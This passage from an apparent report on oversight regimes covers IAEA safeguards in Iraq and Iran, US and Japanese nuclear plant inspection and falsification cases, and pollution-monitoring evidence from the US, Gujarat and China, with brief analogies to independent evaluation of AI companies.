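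The accounts had been accurate for the material they covered. A material balance covers only declared plants, so more precise measurements at Tuwaitha would not have revealed the undeclared ones. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also prepared to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel between two inspections. The war stopped the work. Otherwise, inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel on their next visit, but perhaps only after Iraq had extracted the uranium.

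The agency already had a legal basis to look for undeclared material. The IAEA points out that its standard agreement with NPT members covers all nuclear material in a state, declared or not. In practice, inspectors had concentrated on declared sites. In 1993 the agency began work on ways to check that a declaration was complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept.

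The protocol requires a state to declare much more, including its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuges and other sensitive equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can request "complementary access", usually with 24 hours' notice, to check these declarations or investigate a suspicious location. The notice gives a state time to remove documents, but probably not to clean every surface of uranium particles. The agency still has no right to search a country at will.

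The protocol also allowed a stronger conclusion, that *all* nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. In 2025 the agency reached it for 75 of the 138 states with both the standard agreement and the protocol in force, as Sada El-Balad reports. For the other 63, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, and it continued to look for undeclared activity. The stronger conclusion means that inspectors have looked widely and found no sign of a secret programme, which does not prove that none exists.

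### Iran from 2015 to the 2025 strikes

Iranian dissidents revealed Iran's undeclared nuclear programme in 2002. Years of inspections, sanctions and talks led to an agreement in 2015. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67%, accept unusually close monitoring and provisionally apply the Additional Protocol.

Under the agreement, the agency installed a new instrument, the online enrichment monitor, at the Natanz enrichment plant in 2016. A detector on a pipe measures the amount of uranium-235 in the gas by counting gamma rays of the energy that isotope emits. Pressure and temperature sensors give the total amount of gas. Together, the readings show the level of enrichment continuously, whereas an inspector's gas sample has to go to a laboratory. Cameras and electronic seals covered other parts of the programme, including the workshops that made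 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the agreement's limits in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the centrifuge workshops. The agency's cameras there kept recording under a temporary arrangement, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over if the other parties restored the agreement. The parties never restored it, and the agency never received the recordings.

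In June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj damaged several cameras, and Iran did not produce the memory unit from one of them. According to Crisis Group, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that year that the agency was becoming less confident it could maintain continuity of knowledge because Iran would not give it access to the monitoring equipment. In June 2022 the Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and the online enrichment monitor at Natanz. It let the agency reinstall some equipment in 2023.

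The IAEA found the traces, which were man-made uranium particles, at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan during complementary access in 2019 and 2020. The Additional Protocol worked as designed in at least this case, although inspectors had help in knowing where to look. Israel's prime minister had named Turquzabad in a speech at the United Nations in 2018.

Ordinary inspections of declared plants continued after Iran removed the cameras. In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. Swipe samples they took there contained particles enriched to 83.7%, close to the 90% usually associated with weapons. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and the agency later said it had no more questions about the particles.

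On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

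According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% on 13 June 2025, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The remaining 8 kg was an estimate from operating records and contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The whole stockpile contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Grossi has said the stockpile could supply as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

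### What inspectors can verify in late 2026

Inspections partly resumed in autumn 2025. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures, and inspectors visited undamaged sites, including the Tehran Research Reactor. On 20 November the Board demanded more information about the stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped inspections a second time.

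Since then inspectors have entered only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. They checked the plant's material and design in June and verified its stock of nuclear material in September and October, according to the text of the agency's November report on the Iranian news site Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, counting Bushehr's three units separately. The agency cannot confirm the condition of the other 19 or the location of their nuclear material.

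The highly enriched uranium is the most urgent gap. By November 2026 inspectors had not seen it for 17 months, though the timeliness goal is one month. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that in June Grossi described a "widespread impression" that it was still near Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of it in tunnels. Earlier in the year the agency had noticed regular traffic at the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images, but such images don't show what the vehicles carry.

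The agency also cannot say where the remaining 8,599.6 kg of uranium in gas form is, most of it enriched to 5% or less. It does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, either. It stopped receiving information about them in February 2021, when it lost access to the workshops, more than four years before the first strikes.

Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never entered. They had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. The current reporting rules require a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a facility, but Iran stopped following them in 2021. The older rules normally allowed a state to wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

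None of this shows that Iran has diverted anything. Grossi wrote in his November report that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", which describes what the agency knows, as Tabnak also points out. For the same reason, the agency could not draw a safeguards conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

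If inspectors return and find the containers intact, they can measure the uranium again and compare it with the June 2025 figure. A shortfall would be hard to interpret, because bombs could have destroyed or scattered some of the material. The centrifuges are even harder to account for, because the agency has no recent count of them. Even a full account of the uranium would not rule out a small, undeclared enrichment plant.

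### Whether the monitoring failed

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) reports that the first Trump administration argued that the 2015 agreement with Iran lacked sufficient mechanisms for inspection and verification, and that the agreement's supporters disagreed. On declared uranium, the supporters have been largely right. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025 and had verified about 98% of the most dangerous material. Governments knew that Iran was accumulating it. The safeguards agreement prohibits diverting nuclear material but not enriching uranium to 60%, so it was up to governments to decide what to do about the stockpile.

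The argument that safeguards failed in Iran is stronger for centrifuges and undeclared sites. The agency lost track of centrifuge production in 2021, while its inspectors were still working in the country. It found the uranium particles in 2019 and 2020 and still had no satisfactory explanation for them in 2025. If safeguards are meant to assure other countries that a programme is peaceful, they stopped doing that in Iran well before the bombing began.

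Monitoring therefore worked for the uranium until Iran withdrew access, but the withdrawal exposed a weakness in the monitoring itself, because Iran controlled access throughout and repeatedly reduced it after adverse findings. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, when the Board reported it to the Security Council. It removed the cameras in 2022 after the Board's criticism, and ended the Cairo agreement on the day of the 2025 resolution. The agency can report such steps but cannot reverse them. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and by mid-November inspectors were still shut out of every site except Bushehr.

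Iran blames the attackers for the loss of monitoring. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV. He has a point about June 2025, since the IAEA (2025) itself called the suspension of inspections after the attacks "inevitable". But the attacks do not explain the losses of 2021 and 2022. Damage is also a poor explanation for keeping inspectors out of the Tehran Research Reactor, which the June 2025 strikes did not affect and which inspectors visited that autumn.

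Iran's fear that inspections help its enemies is harder to dismiss. Both rounds of attacks followed findings by the agency, and in 2026 the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said might tempt inspectors to spy. Pilots accepted routine monitoring in aviation because airlines and the regulator promised not to use the data to punish them. Grossi could assure Iran in November that his staff would try to protect confidential information, but he could not promise that governments would not attack the sites. Russia, China and Iran told the Board that full inspections could resume only with guarantees against further attacks, as Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran* reports.

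## Nuclear power plants since 1979: resident inspectors and performance indicators

The IAEA's safeguards track nuclear material, while national regulators judge whether a reactor is safe to run. In the United States, that regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the role from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. In 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed how little the NRC's inspectors saw for themselves.

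### What was known before Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although very little radiation escaped.

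A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, according to the official inquiry, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. The pipe behind the valve was unusually hot, which might have revealed the leak, but it had been hot for weeks. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and a shift supervisor had never seen fewer than 52 lit in that room.

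People at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, already knew about the danger. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors, but the company had not told its customers. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at one of those plants, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. A senior engineer at the company wrote a memo warning colleagues that this mistake could cause a very serious accident. He asked them to send operators clear instructions, but the company had sent none by the time of the Three Mile Island accident 13 months later.

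An NRC inspector tried for about five months to interest the agency in the Davis-Besse incident, and finally took it to two of the commissioners a week before the accident. The NRC had published a description of the incident, but it was headed "valve malfunction" and did not mention that operators had interrupted the cooling.

The Kemeny Commission found that NRC inspectors relied heavily on utilities' self-evaluations. Shortly before the accident, the principal inspector for Unit 2 had completed an inspection by reading company records and interviewing staff, without physically examining any equipment. Utilities also had to report important incidents, but the NRC had no formal system for reviewing the reports, so it could spot a pattern only if someone remembered an earlier case.

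### Inspectors on site, peer review and a data link

The NRC had begun to change its inspections before the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspectors had worked from regional offices and spent only about 25% of their time at plants, much of it reading records, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. In June 1977 the commissioners decided to station a full-time inspector at each operating plant, and the first 20 moved to their plants the following summer. The NRC expanded the programme after the accident, and by December 1982 it had resident inspectors at 82 sites.

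A resident can walk into the control room on an ordinary day and look at a valve without arranging a visit. But a resident who spends years among a plant's staff may start to see things their way, as may an evaluator embedded in an AI company. The NRC planned to move residents at least every five years. GAO objected that residents needed one to two years to learn a plant, and that some would resign rather than move. It preferred frequent visits by supervisors and short assignments at other plants, partly because the NRC had not found lost objectivity to be a significant problem. GAO acknowledged, though, that the NRC's tests for lost objectivity were limited.

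In 1979 the utilities set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, evaluate and rate each plant. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

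INPO cannot fine anyone, but its ratings carry weight, partly because they affect what a plant pays the industry's collective insurer, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* explains. Chief executives also hear the results personally and have to answer to their peers, who have reason to press them because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant. In its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular problems.

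CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that the reports are confidential. As with airlines' flight data, secrecy encourages candour but prevents the public from checking the result. The peer pressure may also work less well on newcomers, because a start-up without an operating reactor has less to lose from an accident elsewhere than a utility with ten. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

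The NRC also required plants to install a display that brings together the most important safety readings, so that operators could assess the plant's condition without scanning hundreds of dials. In 1991 it required almost all operating plants to join the Emergency Response Data System, a direct link from plant computers to the agency's operations centre (NRC, 1991). At a 1986 congressional hearing on the idea, witnesses speculated that such a link might have helped the NRC ask the right questions during the Three Mile Island accident.

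The data link might have helped at Three Mile Island, but only late in the accident. The plant's operator activates the link, and is required to do so only after declaring at least an "alert", the second-lowest of four emergency classes. Staff at Three Mile Island did not declare an emergency until almost three hours after the accident began, because they did not understand what was happening. The link helps the regulator follow an emergency that the plant has already recognised, but it does not provide continuous monitoring of ordinary operation.

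### How the Reactor Oversight Process works

In 2000, the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process for routine supervision. It replaced a grading system that critics considered slow and too dependent on NRC managers' judgement. The process combines performance indicators, which plants calculate and report every quarter, with the findings of NRC inspectors. Each indicator and finding is given a colour. Green means the NRC sees no need for more than its standard, or baseline, inspections, while white, yellow and red indicate increasingly serious problems.

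One indicator counts unplanned scrams, which are rapid shutdowns of the reactor. A plant with frequent scrams probably has unreliable equipment or makes mistakes in operating it, and each scram tests the systems that cool the core. The indicator covers the previous four quarters:

scram rate = 7,000 × number of unplanned scrams ÷ hours the reactor was running

A rate above 3 is white, above 6 yellow and above 25 red. If a reactor runs for 8,000 hours in a year and has three scrams, its rate is 2.6, which is green. A fourth scram would raise the rate to 3.5 and turn the indicator white. Seven scrams in the year would turn it yellow, and 29 would turn it red.

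American reactors now average less than one scram a year, so these thresholds are generous. If a healthy reactor averages one every two years, and scrams occur independently, its chance of four or more in a year is about 0.2%, so false alarms are rare. But if its equipment deteriorated until it averaged two scrams a year, four times as many, the chance of a white indicator in any one year would still be only 14%.

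Plants report this number themselves, but a scram is hard to hide. The operator has to notify the NRC within hours, a resident inspector is usually nearby, and the electricity grid loses a large power station. Outsiders would find it much harder to check an indicator that depended on what the plant chose to record.

Inspection findings cover what the indicators leave out. NRC analysts estimate how much a reactor fault increased the yearly chance of damage to the core. A finding is green if the increase is less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red above that. If a broken pump raises the risk by one in 10,000 per year and stays broken for 30 days, it adds about eight in a million, and the finding is white. The estimate depends on a computer model of the plant and on how long the pump had been broken, which the plant's operator and the NRC may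 disagree about.

The NRC's response depends on the combination of colours. After an isolated white result, it does an extra inspection of the cause. After several white results in the same area, or a yellow one, it inspects more broadly and involves more senior managers. A red result can lead to weeks of inspection by a large team, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down if it loses confidence in the company. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in the best category for 2025 and the other five in the second.

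### Davis-Besse in 2002

The new process had been running for less than two years when it missed a serious fault at Davis-Besse, the plant whose 1977 incident had foreshadowed Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles on top of the reactor vessel found a hole in its steel lid. Boric acid in cooling water leaking from a nozzle had eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel, leaving less than a centimetre of stainless steel lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the top of the reactor.

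Davis-Besse's indicators were green, and the NRC regarded it as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. None of the indicators measured the thickness of the reactor's lid. One tracked leakage, but only against the limit in the plant's licence, and the plant was leaking well below that limit. A leak too small to matter much for the water supply can still destroy the metal around it.

There was plenty of other evidence. Boric acid kept clogging the building's air coolers. Rust blocked the filters of a radiation monitor, and by late 2001 staff were changing them about every other day instead of about once a month. A photograph from the 2000 refuelling showed rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid. NRC inspectors knew of several of these symptoms but treated them as separate maintenance problems.

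The discovery came from an inspection that the NRC requested after another plant found dangerous nozzle cracks in 2001. The agency asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of that year, but Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced that decision. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid. In a 2006 settlement with prosecutors, it paid $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements.

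The NRC gave the corrosion a red finding a year after the workers found the hole. It had the power to act sooner and already had part of the evidence, but no one had connected the pieces of evidence.

### Falsified data in Japan

The cases at Japanese plants involved more deliberate deception. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected the Fukushima Daiichi plant for General Electric, told the Japanese government that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had hidden cracks he found in 1989. Officials passed his name to TEPCO. Two years later, the government and the company disclosed 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection or repair records. TEPCO's leaders resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut for checks.

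Investigators also found that workers had secretly pumped extra air into the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor, during leak tests at one Fukushima Daiichi reactor in 1991 and 1992. In these tests, a plant pressurizes the containment and measures how quickly the pressure falls, so the added air could have given inspectors a false result even if the pressure gauge was accurate.

More cases came out in 2007, after the government told utilities to review their old records. Hokuriku Electric disclosed that control rods had slipped out of its Shika reactor during a test in 1999 and started a chain reaction that lasted 15 minutes. Staff had kept the event out of the plant's records for eight years.

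In the latest case, Chubu Electric wanted to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a stretch of coast at risk of very large earthquakes. It had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience, and it told the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), Japan's regulator since 2012, that it would choose the earthquake model closest to the average of 20. According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits N-Plant Data Fraud Report* (2026), the company has said it had used a different method since at least 2018 and deliberately chosen waves that were not the average.

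Such a choice can make a large difference. Suppose the 20 estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the average. Someone who picked the lowest would understate the shaking by about 19% on average, without altering any of the estimates. The regulator could detect this only by seeing every calculation, including those the company discarded, or by repeating the work itself.

The NRA did not detect the fraud, and in 2023 it called Chubu's estimate "generally appropriate", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*. In February 2025 a whistleblower contacted the NRA, and in December Chubu confirmed the fraud. The NRA then suspended its review of the two reactors. In July 2026 the NRA reported that Chubu had overwritten data after the investigation began, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*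 (2026). The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he suspected a cover-up.

Insiders exposed the fraud at both companies, about a decade after the first false record at TEPCO and at least seven years after it at Chubu. A monitoring system therefore needs to protect insiders who report fraud, and the officials who gave Sugaoka's name to TEPCO made further reports less likely. Chubu's overwriting of its files also shows the value of a tamper-evident archive. If the company had been required to file each calculation with the NRA on the day it was run, any later change would have left two versions.

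### Whether oversight made plants safer

The average American reactor scrammed several times a year around 1980 and less than once a year by 2000. Camacho describes 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and linked it to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. This is reasonable evidence that peer review helped, but it cannot cleanly separate INPO's effect from those of better operator training, new equipment and the NRC's own reforms, because these reached the same plants in the same years and no group of American utilities stayed outside INPO.

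As in aviation, serious accidents are too rare to show the effect directly. If each reactor had a one in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, 95 reactors would have a 78% chance of going 26 years without any core damage. If the risk were half that, the chance would be 88%.

Case studies are more informative about how oversight fails. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the NRC, reviewed safety events at American plants in 2010. It found that problems the plants had recognised but misdiagnosed or left unresolved had caused or worsened many of these events. The same happened at Davis-Besse. This suggests that inspectors should spend time on how a plant follows up on the problems it finds.

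Critics of the cost argue that the system has no way to decide how much safety is enough. Devanney, who writes about nuclear economics, says INPO treats safety as an overriding priority and never weighs it against cost or the harm from other sources of electricity. The objection is serious because coal smoke kills people every year, and a rule that keeps a reactor from running could cause more deaths than it prevents. But it applies much more strongly to expensive design changes and paperwork than to inspections. Suppose an hour of an inspector's time costs a plant $300. Cutting 1,000 hours a year would save $300,000, about what a large reactor earns in eight hours if its electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million.

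### Fewer inspections in 2025 and 2026

The NRC began to reduce its inspections in 2025, when it told inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples each procedure allows instead of a number in the middle of the range, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). President Trump had ordered a broad reform of the agency in May 2025. In March 2026 the commissioners approved a revised programme that cuts baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38%. NRC staff described the revision as the most substantial change since the oversight process began.

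Every operating plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, but outside specialists will come less often. A team will inspect engineering every three years instead of annually, so a fault that appears at a random time and that only this team would notice will go undetected for an average of 18 months instead of six. The commissioners also kept a team inspection of how plants find and correct their own problems, which is the inspection best suited to noticing another case like Davis-Besse. That team will have two members instead of four and cover one area instead of four, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*.

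In April the commissioners also decided that by 2028 plants would lead the mock attacks that test their guards, while the NRC observes (Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

The NRC justifies the cuts by pointing to the industry's improved performance since 2000 and to inspections that took many hours and found very little. Few findings can mean that plants are in good order, but also that inspectors are looking in the wrong place or that operators behave well because they expect a visit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* opposes an earlier industry proposal to replace engineering inspections with self-assessments, and draws a comparison with a town that dismisses its police and then records fewer arrests.

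The effect on detection will depend on which inspection hours the NRC cuts. If 2% of a plant's valves are in the wrong position, an inspector who checks 50 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one. If the inspector checks 38% fewer valves, or 31, the chance falls to 47%. The NRC says some of the cuts will remove duplicated work, and if all of them do, the loss will be smaller. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes one NRC employee as saying that inspectors had made "significant safety findings" that the plants themselves had missed.

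Nieh has also defended the reductions by citing the industry's strong safety culture and INPO's work. In the early 1990s, a member of Congress who was concerned that the NRC might substitute INPO's evaluations for its own oversight asked GAO about it. INPO may well be the more demanding inspector, but its members fund it and its board consists of utility executives. Its reports also stay private, so the public can check less as the NRC relies more on INPO.

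The NRC is also losing the people who would notice if the cuts went too far. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that 510 employees, many of them senior experts, had left in 16 months and that the agency had hired 59 (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). In a letter of 18 September 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), legislators questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight, and gave it 15 days to explain the basis for each change.

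## Pollution and driving hours since 1990: what happened when instruments replaced reports

Serious accidents at reactors and airlines are too rare to show how much monitoring helps. Illegal pollution and excessive driving hours are common, and since 1990 several governments have changed how they check for them. Some made the change on a known date, or at some plants before others, so researchers could compare results with and without it.

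### Sulphur dioxide and the allowance market

In 1990 the US Congress set out to cut the sulphur dioxide from power plants that was acidifying lakes and forests. Under the Acid Rain Program, which took effect in 1995, the government issues a fixed number of allowances each year, and each allowance permits one ton of emissions. A plant can sell allowances it doesn't need, and must buy more if its emissions exceed what it holds. If it is still short at the end of the year, it pays a fine of $2,000 (in 1990 dollars) for every excess ton and gives up future allowances.

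A market of this kind depends on accurate measurement. Suppose a plant emits 50,000 tons a year and its monitor reads 10% low. The plant could sell 5,000 unearned allowances, worth $750,000 at $150 each. The buyer could then emit another 5,000 tons, and total emissions would exceed the cap even though every plant's records showed compliance. A yearly stack test could not prevent this, because it measures emissions only during the test, and the market depends on the total for the year.

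The monitors therefore measure both the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the flue gas and the volume of gas going up the stack. For each hour:

pounds of sulphur dioxide = 1.66 × 10^−7 × concentration (parts per million) × flow (cubic feet per hour)

A plant whose exhaust contains 400 parts per million of a pollutant and flows at 60 million cubic feet an hour emits about 3,980 pounds, or two tons, of it an hour. A 10% error in measuring either the concentration or the flow causes a 10% error in the calculated emissions.

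Every day the plant tests its gas monitor with two samples of known concentration, one near zero and one near the top of the monitor's range. Every quarter it repeats the check with three samples. Once or twice a year, testers put separate equipment in the stack and compare at least nine sets of readings with the plant's own. The plant must adjust its later readings upwards if the monitor reads consistently low, but it may not adjust them downwards if the monitor reads high, so it has a reason to fix a monitor that reads high.

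The program also has rules for filling in missing hours. When a reliable monitor stops for a few hours, the plant fills the gap with the average of the readings just before and after it. For longer gaps, or for a monitor that often fails, the plant must use one of the highest recent readings, and in the worst cases the highest concentration it could produce. A plant that unplugs its monitor therefore uses up more allowances.

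Emissions from the plants in the program fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010. It is hard to say how much of this drop was due to the monitors, because the cap, cheaper low-sulphur coal and later regulations all reduced emissions. The large plants also installed their monitors at about the same time, so there was no comparison group.

### Who pays the checker

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence about checking, although it changed the incentives of the people taking the measurements, not their instruments. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, but the sampling and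 laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different audit arrangement at about half of 473 plants for two years. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

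A one-in-five chance of a recheck strongly deters anyone who cheats regularly. If each visit carries that chance independently, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked.

The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old arrangement and found that the auditors' figures were largely made up. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, whereas the rechecks found 59%. Auditors put 73% of the plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the rechecks. They also missed some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a figure within the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement.

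Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring firms that were more honest. AI companies that choose and pay their own outside evaluators create the same conflict of interest.

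Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was less than half the limit, so plants with small violations had little reason to cut pollution even when their reports were accurate.

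The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated effect dropped to 0.11. They changed auditors' assignment, payment and rechecking at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. The trial lasted two years, which may be too short for auditors to learn how to corrupt the people rechecking them.

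### Who holds the data

Chinese cities had a similar conflict of interest. Local officials collected the air-quality data that the central government used to judge them, and they sent it to Beijing without outside validation. They could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014, the central government connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to Beijing and the public in real time. The system also flagged stations whose readings were inconsistent with those of nearby stations.

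In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied 654 stations before and after each city's changeover. They looked at PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), which stations kept measuring with the same equipment and method. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. According to an earlier draft of the paper, that percentage is relative to the average after the change (35 of 99.5 micrograms per cubic metre), so the old figures had left out about a third of the pollution. Satellite measurements showed no such jump, so the air had probably not become dirtier.

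Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues analysed separately, 33 showed clear signs of under-reporting, which was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Automation also raised the minimum data required for a daily average from 12 hours to 20, so filling unintentional gaps could explain part of the jump in reported pollution. But random gaps would not lower the average, so a rise this large means the missing or altered readings were mostly from times of high pollution.

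The false figures probably harmed residents. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, but the government was publicising air pollution at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from the new readings.

Even when a station is automated, its operator may be open to influence. China assigns outside firms to run the stations, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines cities that award contracts to the firm running theirs. These cities pay the firm that monitors them, as Gujarat's plants paid their auditors. The paper finds that air pollution drops noticeably around the time a city signs such a contract. It also finds that one reform led to more of these contracts under officials young enough for promotion, but not under those aged 58 or older, which suggests that officials use the contracts to improve their record.

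### Days without a reading

In the United States, EPA judges whether counties meet the national limits for airborne particles partly from filters that staff collect and weigh by hand. EPA estimated in 1993 that daily sampling cost about $41,000 a year at each station, compared with about $21,000 for sampling every sixth day. Many stations therefore sampled only every sixth day. EPA published the dates before the year began, so polluters could know in advance which days those stations would not monitor.

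Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 stations in 563 counties on the one day in six when they took samples and the five days when they did not. On average, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on days without sampling. Weekly traffic patterns cannot easily explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn.

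Two further comparisons make deliberate avoidance the most likely explanation. There was no gap on the same schedule of days around stations that sampled every day. The gap also disappeared where a station on the six-day schedule closed, because pollution rose on the former sampling days.

The average gap of 1.6% is small, but it was larger when the result mattered more, exceeding 7% after months in which a county's fine-particle level had been above the annual standard. If a county's true average is 15.9 units against a limit of 15, and the air is 7% dirtier on unsampled days than on sampling days, the station will record about 15.0 and the county may avoid penalties. The satellite figure does not match exactly what people breathe, because the satellite measures the whole column of air and only at about 10:30 in the morning.

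It is less clear who was responsible. Factories would have struggled to coordinate across a county, but local governments can ask everyone to cut back at once by issuing an air-quality warning. Zou found that governments were 10% more likely to begin a warning on a sampling day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings studied, so warnings are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can adjust their output, were also more likely to have large gaps.

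At stations that sampled every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Sampling every third day instead of every sixth might therefore remove most of the problem without the cost of daily sampling. Random dates would also make avoidance harder, but EPA chose a regular cycle because it is simpler to administer.

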